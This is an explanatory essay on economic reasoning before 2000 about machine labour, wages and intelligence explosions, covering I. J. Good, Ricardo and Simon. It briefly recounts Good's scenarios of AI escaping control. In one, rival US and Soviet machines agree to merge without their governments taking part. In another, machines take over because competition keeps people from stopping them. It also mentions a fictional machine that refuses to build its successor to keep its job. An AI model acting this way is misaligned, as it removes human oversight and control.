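# Economic reasoning about robots, uploads and ultraintelligent machines before 2000

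## Labour, capital and machines: the ideas the forecasts relied on

Between about 1960 and 1999, a few scientists and engineers tried to work out what would happen to economic growth, wages and invention if machines could do all human work, including scientific research. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an *ultraintelligent machine*, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good's article with the basic argument that such machines would design better ones. Herbert Simon and Nils Nilsson, both pioneers of artificial intelligence, wrote about jobs and wages. A NASA study group designed a lunar factory that would copy itself, and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff calculated how quickly machines might speed up their own research. The roboticists James Albus and Hans Moravec described industries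 run by robots. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined an economy of *uploads*, computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. A few years later Hanson built a formal growth model of machine intelligence.

Their arguments rest on a handful of economic ideas, most of them older than the computer.

### Output from labour and capital

A *production function* is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology in use. Labour is work, counted in hours or in workers. Capital is the durable equipment that people have built in order to produce with it, such as machines, buildings and roads. Technology is the know-how that determines how much a given quantity of labour and capital will yield. The best-known version, the Cobb-Douglas function, can be written

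Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, A technology, K capital and L labour. Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 used a function of this kind, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) recounts, and economists still reach for it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) combines human and artificial labour into one input and sets it beside physical capital in a Cobb-Douglas formula.

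The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, defend this by arguing that if the earth were doubled, with all its labour and capital, output would presumably double too.

The formula also determines how output is divided between workers and the owners of capital. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market it sets that input's pay. Rivals will hire away workers who are paid less than they add to output, and a firm that pays them more than that loses money. Here the marginal product of labour is 0.7 × Y/L, so workers receive 70% of output and the owners of capital 30%. That is close to the actual division in rich countries, where capital's share has long been around a third.

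Take an economy with 100 units of each input and an output of 100:

| Capital | Labour | Output | Pay per unit of labour | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 100 | 123 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 200 | 162 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Doubling capital alone raises output by about 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. The next doubling adds another 23% but takes twice as much new capital. After ten doublings, the economy has about a thousand times its original capital but only eight times its original output. Each doubling also cuts the return on a unit of capital by about 38%. If a country's workforce and technology stay fixed, its growth rate will therefore fall towards zero even if it keeps saving and investing steadily.

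If anything, Cobb-Douglas overstates how much extra capital can raise output. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that labour and capital are harder to substitute for each other than this formula implies. If so, extra capital pushes output towards a ceiling set by the available labour, and growth stops.

Output per person has nevertheless grown for two centuries, and in this framework the reason is technology that makes each hour of work count for more. Trammell and Korinek's 2023 revision, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, puts the pace in the developed world at about 2% a year. A handy way to read such figures is the *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double, which is about 70 divided by its yearly percentage growth. At 2% that is 35 years; at 7% it is ten. (The rule drifts at very high rates. Something that grows by 100% a year doubles in twelve months, where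 the rule gives a little over eight.)

### Complements and substitutes

A machine *complements* workers if it raises the value of their work, and *substitutes* for them if it does the work instead. The capital in the table is a complement, because doubling it raises pay by 23%.

The English cotton trade went through both experiences within about two generations. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) trace the change in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. Machines had replaced most of the spinners' labour, but people still wove the yarn by hand, so cheap yarn made weavers more valuable and many former spinners took up weaving. The power loom then mechanised weaving too, and handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell from about 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a fall of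 more than half after allowing for prices.

Power looms probably do not explain all of that fall. Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, when cotton factories employed some 11,000 weavers and 240,000 still worked at handlooms. Weaving was also easy to learn and cheap to enter, and the number of handloom weavers had grown by almost a third since 1806. As the third row of the table shows, adding workers to a trade lowers the marginal product of each, even without competition from machines.

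The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, exactly one in a Cobb-Douglas production function, and infinite for perfect substitutes, since everyone buys whichever is cheaper. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on workers depends on this elasticity. More AI raises output per worker at every elasticity. It reduces labour's share of income once the elasticity exceeds one, but reduces the wage itself only at a much higher value, outside the range of existing estimates.

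The early writers mostly went straight to the far end of the scale, to machines that could take over a person's job entirely.

### Labour that investment can increase

*Machine labour* is work done by robots, software or uploads that could fully replace a human worker in a job. In the production function, it is added to human labour under L. Capital is *accumulable*, meaning that people can increase it by investing output, whereas the human workforce grows at the pace at which families have and raise children. Machine labour makes the labour input accumulable too, so an economy can reach the bottom row of the table by investment alone.

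Suppose machines already far outnumber human workers, and the whole stock of machine workers and ordinary equipment produces a fifth of its own value each year, after wear and tear. If the owners reinvest half of this, the stock grows by 10% a year and doubles in seven years. Output doubles with it, without any new invention. The return on each unit stays the same, so the next doubling also takes seven years. With a fixed workforce, the same policy would have led to that 38% drop in returns at the first doubling. Trammell and Korinek point out that if the machines also improve, growth accelerates.

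Wages can fall even as output per person rises sharply. In the third row of the table, machine workers equal in number to the human workforce arrive before anyone has built more ordinary capital. Output rises by 62%, but pay per unit of labour falls by 19%. Human workers' total earnings fall from 70 to 57, while the income of the owners of capital and machines rises from 30 to about 106, out of which they have to cover the cost of the new machines. Pay falls because it depends on output per *worker*, and half the workers are now machines.

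If ordinary capital then doubles as well, pay rises back to 0.70. So machine labour doesn't have to lower wages, but it does cap them. No employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job equally well, so the cap falls as machines get cheaper.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), Anton Korinek describes land as the bottleneck on output before industrialisation and labour as the bottleneck since. Machines able to do all human work would remove the labour bottleneck. Something else may then limit output, and land, raw materials and perhaps energy could become relatively more valuable.

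### Malthus and the subsistence wage

The economics of a world short of land predates industrial growth. The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus published its classic statement, *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, in 1798. When pay rises above what a family needs to live on, more children are born and more survive. They grow up to work the same land, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so pay falls. The population stops growing when pay returns to the *subsistence wage*, the lowest pay on which a worker can keep working.

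The formula above shows how strong this pressure is if land replaces capital, with the same exponent of 0.3. A better plough that raises output by 10% also raises pay by 10% at first. Population then grows until pay returns to its old level, which takes about 37% more people. Total output and the landlords' rents also end up about 37% higher.

Industrial economies escaped the Malthusian trap because output grew faster than population. According to Korinek, living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson argued in a 1994 essay that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon exceed the fastest rate at which people can have babies, and wealth per person would have to rise.

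That protection depends on the supply of workers growing slowly. Factories could build machine workers as fast as buyers would pay for them, and competition among the machines could push wages down to a machine's subsistence level, which is only the cost of its hardware, power and repairs. Hanson notes in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* that wages might then fall below what a human needs to live on. People who owned machines or land could still grow richer, like the landlord with the better plough, but people with only their labour to sell could not.

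### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the generation after Adam Smith, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this view in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and built around a worked example.

Ricardo gave the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the wage money and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine, so the year ends with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before and takes the usual £2,000 profit, but this leaves only £5,500 for the next year's wages.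 From then on, the business can maintain that profit by producing only £7,500 a year. The owner loses nothing, although total production has halved and many workers have lost their jobs. Ricardo concluded that the labourers' belief that machinery often hurts them was "conformable to the correct principles of political economy".

Ricardo hedged this heavily. He argued that inventions arrive gradually and are mostly funded by new savings, so they seldom drain an existing wage fund all at once. Cheaper goods also make saving easier, and the extra savings can in time employ as many people as before. He warned against discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad. Capital kept at home must create some demand for labour, he reasoned, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

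Machine labour takes away this last reassurance, as Ricardo recognised. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a letter of June 1821 in which he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour.

The chapter also contains a case closer to machine labour than the £20,000 example, in which horses are in effect workers with a different subsistence cost. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would yield a bigger harvest if fed to horses, and replaces those fifty. Total production may well rise this time, but the fifty men lose unless the gain is large enough to employ them as well as the horses.

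Economists continued to argue over Ricardo's reasoning, particularly his claim that a profitable invention could reduce total output. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought this claim was wrong, but Paul Samuelson's *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) proved it with an example about robots. The proof keeps Ricardo's assumption that the labour supply adjusts until wages are at subsistence. In the example, population shrinks, and total wages fall by more than rent and interest rise. This settles the logical question in Ricardo's favour, but the fall in output depends on Malthus's population mechanism, which no longer describes rich countries.

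### Why the subject fell to outsiders

For most of the time between Ricardo and Samuelson, economists had little practical reason to worry that machines would fully replace human labour. Hanson remarks in introducing the growth model that machines since 1821 seemed mostly to have complemented labour, and the standard view was that they would continue to do so. John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief were famous exceptions. Growth theory developed around two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor set out in 1957: a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labour share. A machine that could do any job could have upset both regularities, but no such machine existed to study.

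Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics started from their fields' explicit goal of building machines that could do everything people do, so they naturally asked what would follow if they succeeded. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research before writing the 1994 essay, which appeared in the futurist magazine *Extropy*. He was working at Berkeley's School of Public Health when he drafted the growth model. Simon is a partial exception because he won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, though for work on how organisations make decisions. Hanson found that economists had done "very little research" on the long-run consequences of machine intelligence.

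Working outside economics left gaps in the forecasters' models. Trammell and Korinek observe that most of the models in Anders Sandberg's 2013 overview of the field do not try to explain how artificial intelligence would fit into standard economic theory. Many describe how fast machines might improve or multiply but leave out wages, prices and who would pay for the machines.

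## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and what it would be worth

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, returned repeatedly to the subject of ultraintelligent machines between 1951 and 1965. He asked what such a machine would cost, what it would be worth and whether anyone would pay for it, but he wrote little about wages.

The earliest text Good later cited for the idea is his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), in which he guessed that a machine would overtake people intellectually at about the point where it could do its own programming. Programmers then had to spell out every step a computer took. A machine that wrote its own programs could improve them without a programmer.

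By December 1958, when Good lectured at an IBM laboratory, he had expanded the remark into a forecast about all work. In the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he supposed that someone designs a good enough machine for perhaps $100 million and sets it to design a better one. An "explosion" follows, machines take over every problem in science and technology, and people no longer need to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989.

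He also worried about the speed of the change. If a mechanical brain is not much use until it nears a critical size, the world will go very quickly from having no good machines to having many superb ones. Good therefore valued the modest programs that researchers were writing for ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

### The lizard, the baby and Newton

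Good first described how the costs might build up in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an essay in an anthology he helped to edit. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million or so involved human forms. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the infant Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far cheaper one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science had before.

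Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes his cost estimate as $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The estimate was high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. Good added that it might be too high, since electronic parts would soon work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

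The essay also contains Good's most direct comment on jobs. The main machines would design "low-grade robots" that took orders from people, though the robots' brains would probably be inside the main machines and control the bodies remotely. These robots would be efficient enough to cause unemployment, and the elimination of disease would cause overpopulation. Good proposed asking the machines for political and economic advice, which they would need to give to compensate for the problems their existence caused. He did not ask how far pay would fall or who would own the robots. In the next piece in the anthology, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge suggested that unemployment is harder than most jobs and deserves matching pay, high enough that people would willingly give up half of it to work.

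Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, computers would still transform research and trading, translate languages and write passable music, but any explosion in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses.

### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known version takes up a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long chapter that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. It has four steps:

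1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, and human intelligence is soon far behind.
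4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

This argument has a gap at its third step, so it falls short of the "simple and elegant proof" that James Barrat calls it in Gizmodo. The definition compares the machine with individual people, but a large team will have built it, using the work of thousands of other scientists and engineers. A machine could surpass every member of the team and still design more slowly than all of them together, unless its owners could afford many copies.

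If the machine does outclass the whole team that designed it, it can design a machine at least as good as itself, because the team did, and presumably one that is somewhat better. An explosion needs a long series of such improvements, and the definition leaves open whether later ones will be as large or come as quickly as the first. Ray Solomonoff later tried to calculate the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, also treats Good's paragraph as a problem about growth rates, asking how much additional intelligence a machine gains by reinvesting the intelligence it has.

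Good answered an objection from science fiction, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

The "last invention" in the fourth step concerns technology, the A in the production function, which human researchers have always supplied. If machines can do research, investment can increase the supply of inventors as well as workers. Good wrote that people would no longer *need* to invent, which doesn't rule out their continuing to do so or settle whether they would share in the proceeds.

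His proviso is harder to meet than it seems. Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to rely on advice from a machine that they did not yet control and that could outthink them. Its builders would need to have made it fairly docile already. In the 1959 lecture, Good likewise advised giving machines the aim of serving people, but he offered no method for doing it. In 1962 he proposed that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge, with neither government taking part in the decision.

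Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in close partnership, with the computer contributing speed and accuracy and the person imagination. In economic terms, the two would be complements. But he noticed that computers could take over some of the work that seemed to need imagination. Much of what seems imaginative to an amateur chess player is routine to a master, and routine work can be programmed.

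### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a physicist who had edited an early popular book on computers, said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way.

Good conceded that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would be a bad buy. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the money. The buyer would then have something that no number of ordinary births could provide.

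Bowden's objection also applies only to the first machine. A firm choosing between a person and a machine cares about the price of the thousandth copy, and in the 1962 essay the first task people give the new machine is to design a far more economical one. If it succeeds, even a machine of ordinary ability may become cheaper than a person, reversing Bowden's comparison. Good did not make this reply, although it bears more directly on wages than the one he gave.

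Good offered no derivation for "double the cost". The nearest thing to one is the example of Newton, whose brain presumably took about as many resources to grow and feed as anyone else's. People can evidently differ greatly in ability without differing much in materials. But an ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass Newton too, and the example doesn't show what that would cost.

Good's remarks about other animals weaken his argument. He cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. He also noted that chimpanzees have almost as many neurons in the cortex as humans do. If these figures are right, the number of neurons alone explains little about intelligence, and twice as many artificial neurons might achieve little. In a footnote to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would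 become unmanageable, as some businesses and countries do. He preferred to explain the limits of human brains by the more mundane fact that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, a problem a machine would not have.

Speed is a better argument for Good's position. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and he expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. A machine organised like the brain but built from parts a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and would need no more parts than a human-level machine running at human speed.

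Much therefore depends on how people reach human-level machine intelligence. According to the online summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, Chalmers's defence of the argument rests on the premise that they will probably use a method they can extend to go further. Copying a brain may not be such a method, because a perfect copy of a person is only as clever as that person. Good wanted a very large artificial neural network, partly inspired by the brain, that would learn as a child does. Its builders could enlarge it, but they would have to test whether that made it cleverer.

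### A million Keyneses

To estimate how much a machine might be worth, Good started from an existing estimate of the value of one person's ideas. C. F. Carter, probably the economist Charles Carter, had estimated in 1963 that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million (£10^11) to the world, about three years of Britain's national output at the time. Good repeated the figure without explaining how Carter had reached it, and used it to define a unit, the keynes.

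An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more. Good reasoned that it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, so valuing it at a million keynes, or a *megakeynes*, "might not be extravagant". That is £10^17, or about £30 million for each of the roughly three billion people then alive.

He then estimated that $100 billion might pay for a simulation of a whole brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron, which implies ten billion neurons. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, that was about £36 billion, or a little over a third of a keynes. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, a *millikeynes*, which is £10^8 or $280 million. He remarked that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

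Good's general rule for decisions was to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. If money stands in for utility, a project breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the value of the prize:

| Amount spent | Break-even chance if the machine is worth a megakeynes | Break-even chance if it is worth one keynes |
|---|---|---|
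| A millikeynes (£10^8) | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| A whole brain at $10 a neuron (£3.6 × 10^10) | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 2.8 |

A one-in-a-billion chance of a megakeynes would be worth a millikeynes. Good gave his own figure for the chance that would justify the spending, but its exponent is in doubt. An online transcript of the chapter prints it as "108", with a transcriber's note to check the superscript. A probability cannot exceed one, so a minus sign must be missing, and Good probably wrote 10^-8, or one in 100 million. That is ten times the break-even chance, so the expected return would be ten times the outlay. The 8 could also be a misread 3. A chance of 10^-3 would justify spending a millikeynes even if the machine were worth no more than Keynes.

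At Good's price of ten dollars a neuron, a millikeynes, or $280 million, would have bought 28 million neurons, about 0.3% of the number required. To simulate the whole brain on that budget, engineers would have had to get the price below three cents a neuron. The 1962 estimate had implied about five cents, so the two budgets are similar and the estimates differ mainly in the assumed price of parts.

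This gap explains why Good was interested in economical design. He suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers, so that two of them could connect by tuning to nearby frequencies instead of through a wire. He also argued that a machine should store what statements mean and discard their wording. If each idea has a hundred possible wordings (a number he called a pure guess), storing only the meaning cuts the space needed for ideas by a factor of 100 and the number of links between pairs of ideas by a factor of 10,000. He thought it just possible that the machine could manage with far fewer parts than a brain, because neurons are unreliable and much of the brain's activity may be there to compensate.

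### Who would pay

The machine's enormous estimated value does little to solve the problem of funding it. Keynes may have been worth £100,000 million to the world, but he collected only a minute fraction of that, because anyone can use an economic idea without paying its author. Investors in an ultraintelligent machine would likewise count only the part of its value that they could charge for. Most of the megakeynes comes from the survival of the human race, and investors could not charge future generations for that. Good seems to have expected philanthropists or governments to pay, since he predicted that by about 1980 people and computers together would do impressive work that would encourage the "donation of large grants".

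A machine's value also doesn't guarantee that anyone can afford it. If going beyond human level multiplied the cost of a simulated brain by a thousand instead of by two, the machine would cost $100 trillion. That is a tiny fraction of a megakeynes, but it was several decades of world output in the 1960s. Good's valuation would justify almost any cost, but his assumption that the cost would only double matters because someone has to be able to pay it.

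The calculation also justifies too many projects to help anyone choose between them. If success is worth £10^17, a plan costing £10^8 is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds one in a billion, and nobody can tell a chance of that size from one a hundred times smaller. The calculation supports spending something on the problem, but it can't show whether Good's neural network was a better investment than the chess and theorem-proving programs of the day, both of which he wanted people to pursue.

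### Experiments and factories

Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, but improving a machine also involves making parts, assembling them, supplying power and testing the design. Suppose that a new generation of machines takes five years, two for design and three for construction, testing and training. A designer that finished its work instantly would shorten this to three years, and more intelligence applied to design alone would not shorten it further. The machine could also design faster factories, but people or robots would then have to build them.

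Good expected the builders of his machine to work out its details by trial and error, through successive rounds of speculation, theory and experiment. He warned that experiments on his theory of the brain would be laborious and expensive. He also expected a human instructor to train the machine with rewards and punishments, at least until it could teach the instructor, and faster circuits would not make the instructor work any faster.

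Good's 1951 threshold avoids part of this difficulty. A machine that rewrites its own programs can become more capable on its existing hardware, without a new factory. In 1962 Good thought that better programming techniques were speeding up work on artificial intelligence even more than better computers were. If that continued, construction would slow an intelligence explosion much less than the five-year example suggests, although the machine would still need computing time to test each new program.

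Other sciences have no such workaround. Good predicted that medicine would make giant strides every month, but a trial of a drug for a slow disease takes years, however clever the person or machine who designed it. In a note at the end of the 1962 essay, an editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research, where a simpler explanation for the lack of progress is that psychic phenomena do not exist. The general point still holds, and Good did not address it in his 1965 argument.

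### A value whose sign is uncertain

Immediately after calling the machine worth far more than Keynes, Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. But he then treated the value as positive when he calculated how much spending it would justify.

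Uncertainty about whether the machine's value is positive or negative changes the result far more than any error in the exponents. Suppose that a working machine may turn out well, with a gain of a megakeynes, or badly, with a loss of the same size. If the chance of a good outcome is 60%, the average value of a working machine falls to a fifth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of building one with a millikeynes rises from one in a billion to five in a billion, so the project still looks like a bargain. At 50% the average value is zero, and no chance of success can justify any spending. At 40% it is negative, and a higher chance of success makes the project worse. If the loss from a bad outcome is larger than the gain from a good one, the break-even chance of a good outcome rises above 50%.

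Gains and losses here are relative to what would happen without the machine. Good, writing during the Cold War, opened the chapter by declaring that the survival of man depended on building one early, which implies that he thought humanity's prospects were otherwise poor. Someone who puts the chance of long-run survival at 30% without the machine and 60% with it should want to build it, despite a 40% risk of disaster. If they thought the chance without it was 80%, they should not want to build it. According to Wikipedia's article on him, Good later suspected that "survival" in that opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines taking over.

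## Herbert Simon and Nils Nilsson on wages when machines can do any job

Good expected the first intelligent machines to put people out of work. Herbert Simon was just as confident about the machines, but he thought people would stay employed at rising wages. He argued both positions in essays collected as *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord, an online catalogue of AI predictions, lists this forecast as a miss for 1985. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell expected a program to do practically everything a human brain can. Simon was also standing by a 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

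Simon was optimistic about wages because he thought people would keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of work, and that the gains from new technology would go to labour as long as the interest rate stayed roughly constant.

### Comparative advantage

Under Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, tasks should go to whoever is relatively better at them. Suppose a machine can type 100 letters or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can type 5 letters or do 2 repairs. The machine is better at both, but each repair it does means 10 fewer letters typed, while each repair the person does means only two and a half fewer. The two together therefore get the most done if the person does repairs.

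Simon applied this to factories and offices in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which looked ahead to 1985. Langlois (2002) quotes its main passage in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon wrote that machines had already replaced people as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive tasks of eye and hand. People kept their greatest advantage in solving problems flexibly, adapting their senses and hands to different tasks, and moving over rough ground to wherever they were needed.

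Langlois thought these predictions had held up remarkably well by 2002. He argued that even if engineers could build a machine with general abilities, it would usually be cheaper to build one that does a single well-defined task. As markets grow, such machines take over the well-defined tasks and people shift to work that needs judgement, perception and moving about. This argument depends on specialised machines staying cheaper than general ones, and engineering costs could change.

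Comparative advantage is also a poor guide to pay. In the example, the person's hour of repairs saves the machine 12 minutes. If machine time costs $50 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $10 for that hour. If it costs $5 an hour, the limit is $1. At either price the person has a comparative advantage in repairs and can always find something useful to do, but may not be able to live on the pay.

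### Why Simon expected wages to rise

Simon's argument about interest rates does address pay. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) works through it from the opening chapter of the 1965 book. Simon imagined an economy that produces a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital to produce more. Saving can increase the amount of capital, but nothing can increase the number of workers. Competition keeps the price of the good equal to the cost of making it:

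w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the wage, a the labour needed for one unit of output, r the interest rate and b the capital needed. Production uses up the capital, so b is multiplied by 1 + r to repay its owner with interest. The interest rate depends on how willing people are to save. If capital earns more than they require, they save more until the return comes back down.

Suppose that $100 of output takes two hours of work and $40 of capital, and that interest is 5%. The capital costs $42. That leaves $58 for two hours' work, or $29 an hour. The table shows what happens to the wage if firms switch to a different method:

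| Labour per $100 of output | Capital per $100 of output | Interest rate | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $40 | 5% | $29.00 |
| 1 hour | $40 | 5% | $58.00 |
| 2 hours | $30 | 5% | $34.25 |
| 1 hour | $60 | 5% | $37.00 |
| 1 hour | $60 | 20% | $28.00 |

Halving the labour requirement doubles the wage because firms using the new method make unusually large profits at the old wage, so they expand and compete for workers. If savers will supply any amount of capital at 5%, they can't keep the extra profit for long, and wages rise until it is gone. Wages also rise when a method saves capital, or when it saves labour but uses more capital. Firms adopt a method only if it is cheaper at current wages and interest rates, so at a constant interest rate any method they adopt must raise the wage.

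Simon recognised one exception. A method that needs much more capital could make capital scarce and sharply raise interest rates. In the last row of the table, interest has risen to 20% and the wage is slightly lower than at the start. The wage would equal its starting level at an interest rate of about 18%.

The Cobb-Douglas production function gives an idea of how large the gain could be. If technology doubles what every combination of labour and capital can produce, output and wages double at once. The return on capital also doubles, which encourages people to save and invest until it falls back to its original level. Since that return is 0.3 × Y/K, capital must end up growing by the same factor, g, as output. This means g = 2 × g^0.3, so g is 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. The wage is 0.7 × Y/L and the number of workers hasn't changed, so it also rises 2.7 times. Each unit of capital earns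 what it did before, so owners of capital receive more in total only because they have saved more.

Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning rediscovered Simon's result in 2019, in a more general model with several goods and several kinds of worker. They found that new technology is unlikely to lower everyone's wages, and that it raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Some groups of workers can still lose. The result depends heavily on the fixed interest rate. In a comment on Digitopoly's article, the economist Benjamin Moll noted that he and two colleagues overturn the result by making the supply of capital less responsive.

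### The argument over abundance

Simon's critics in the 1960s mostly attacked his income forecasts, not this reasoning. Simon expected the average American family to earn $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a review by the economist Robert Heilbroner, who extended the forecast at 3% a year to $112,000 by 2045. Heilbroner found it hard to believe that demand would not reach a ceiling by then.

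Simon replied in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* in May 1966 that people, given a little warning, could think of reasonable ways to spend $112,000. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. He complained that Heilbroner had not discussed the reasoning in Simon's first chapter. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, he mocked the prophets of automation for predicting both that people would have far too much to eat and that, being jobless, they would have no money to buy food.

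Wage figures from the period supported Simon. According to Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, average factory pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.80 an hour in 1949 to $2.60 in the mid-1960s. This is good evidence against a shortage of demand. But the machines of those years needed human operators, so the figures can't show what would happen to pay once machines could run without people.

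### A machine that can do the whole job

A machine that can do a worker's entire job caps the wage at the machine's yearly cost. Suppose the machine costs $400,000 and doesn't wear out, and the employer can borrow at 5%. The cap is then $20,000 a year. If the machine's price halves, the cap falls to $10,000.

The cap rises if the machine wears out after ten years, because paying off the loan in that time costs about $52,000 a year. But a machine that works three shifts a day replaces three people, which lowers the cap by reducing the cost of replacing each person to about $17,000 a year.

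A fall in dollar wages doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, so this need not contradict Simon. Cheap machines also make goods cheaper, and a worker whose pay halves while prices fall by two-thirds can buy more than before. In Simon's economy, prices would fall at least as far as wages. Firms could still use the old method of production, so competition would keep the price of the good no higher than that method's cost. At the old interest rate, this guarantees that an hour's pay buys at least as much as before.

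Workers can lose only if interest rates rise, or if something other than labour, such as land, is also scarce.

Full automation raises interest rates in the way Simon treated as an exception. Suppose someone invents a method that makes $100 of output from $90 of capital and no labour. It yields 11%, and people respond by saving more. Previously, extra saving brought the return back down to 5%, because new capital needed workers and their number was limited. The automatic method needs no workers, so it yields 11% no matter how much people invest in it.

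Firms that still employ people now have to pay 11% for their capital too. With the original method, capital costs about $44, which leaves about $56 for two hours of work, so the wage falls from $29 to just under $28. If the automatic method improves until it needs only $80 of capital, the return rises to 25% and the wage falls to $25. At $50 of capital, the wage is $10. People with savings do very well in this economy, and total output can keep growing as long as they reinvest, but people who live on their wages get steadily poorer.

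Simon's proof therefore assumes that every method of production needs some human labour. That assumption would have been false if his own technological forecast had come true.

### Leontief's horses

According to Digitopoly, Simon argued in the same opening chapter that horses were a poor guide to what would happen to workers. The number of horses depended on the market and soon fell when demand did. The number of people doesn't adjust like that, so labour stays scarce and workers receive the gains from progress.

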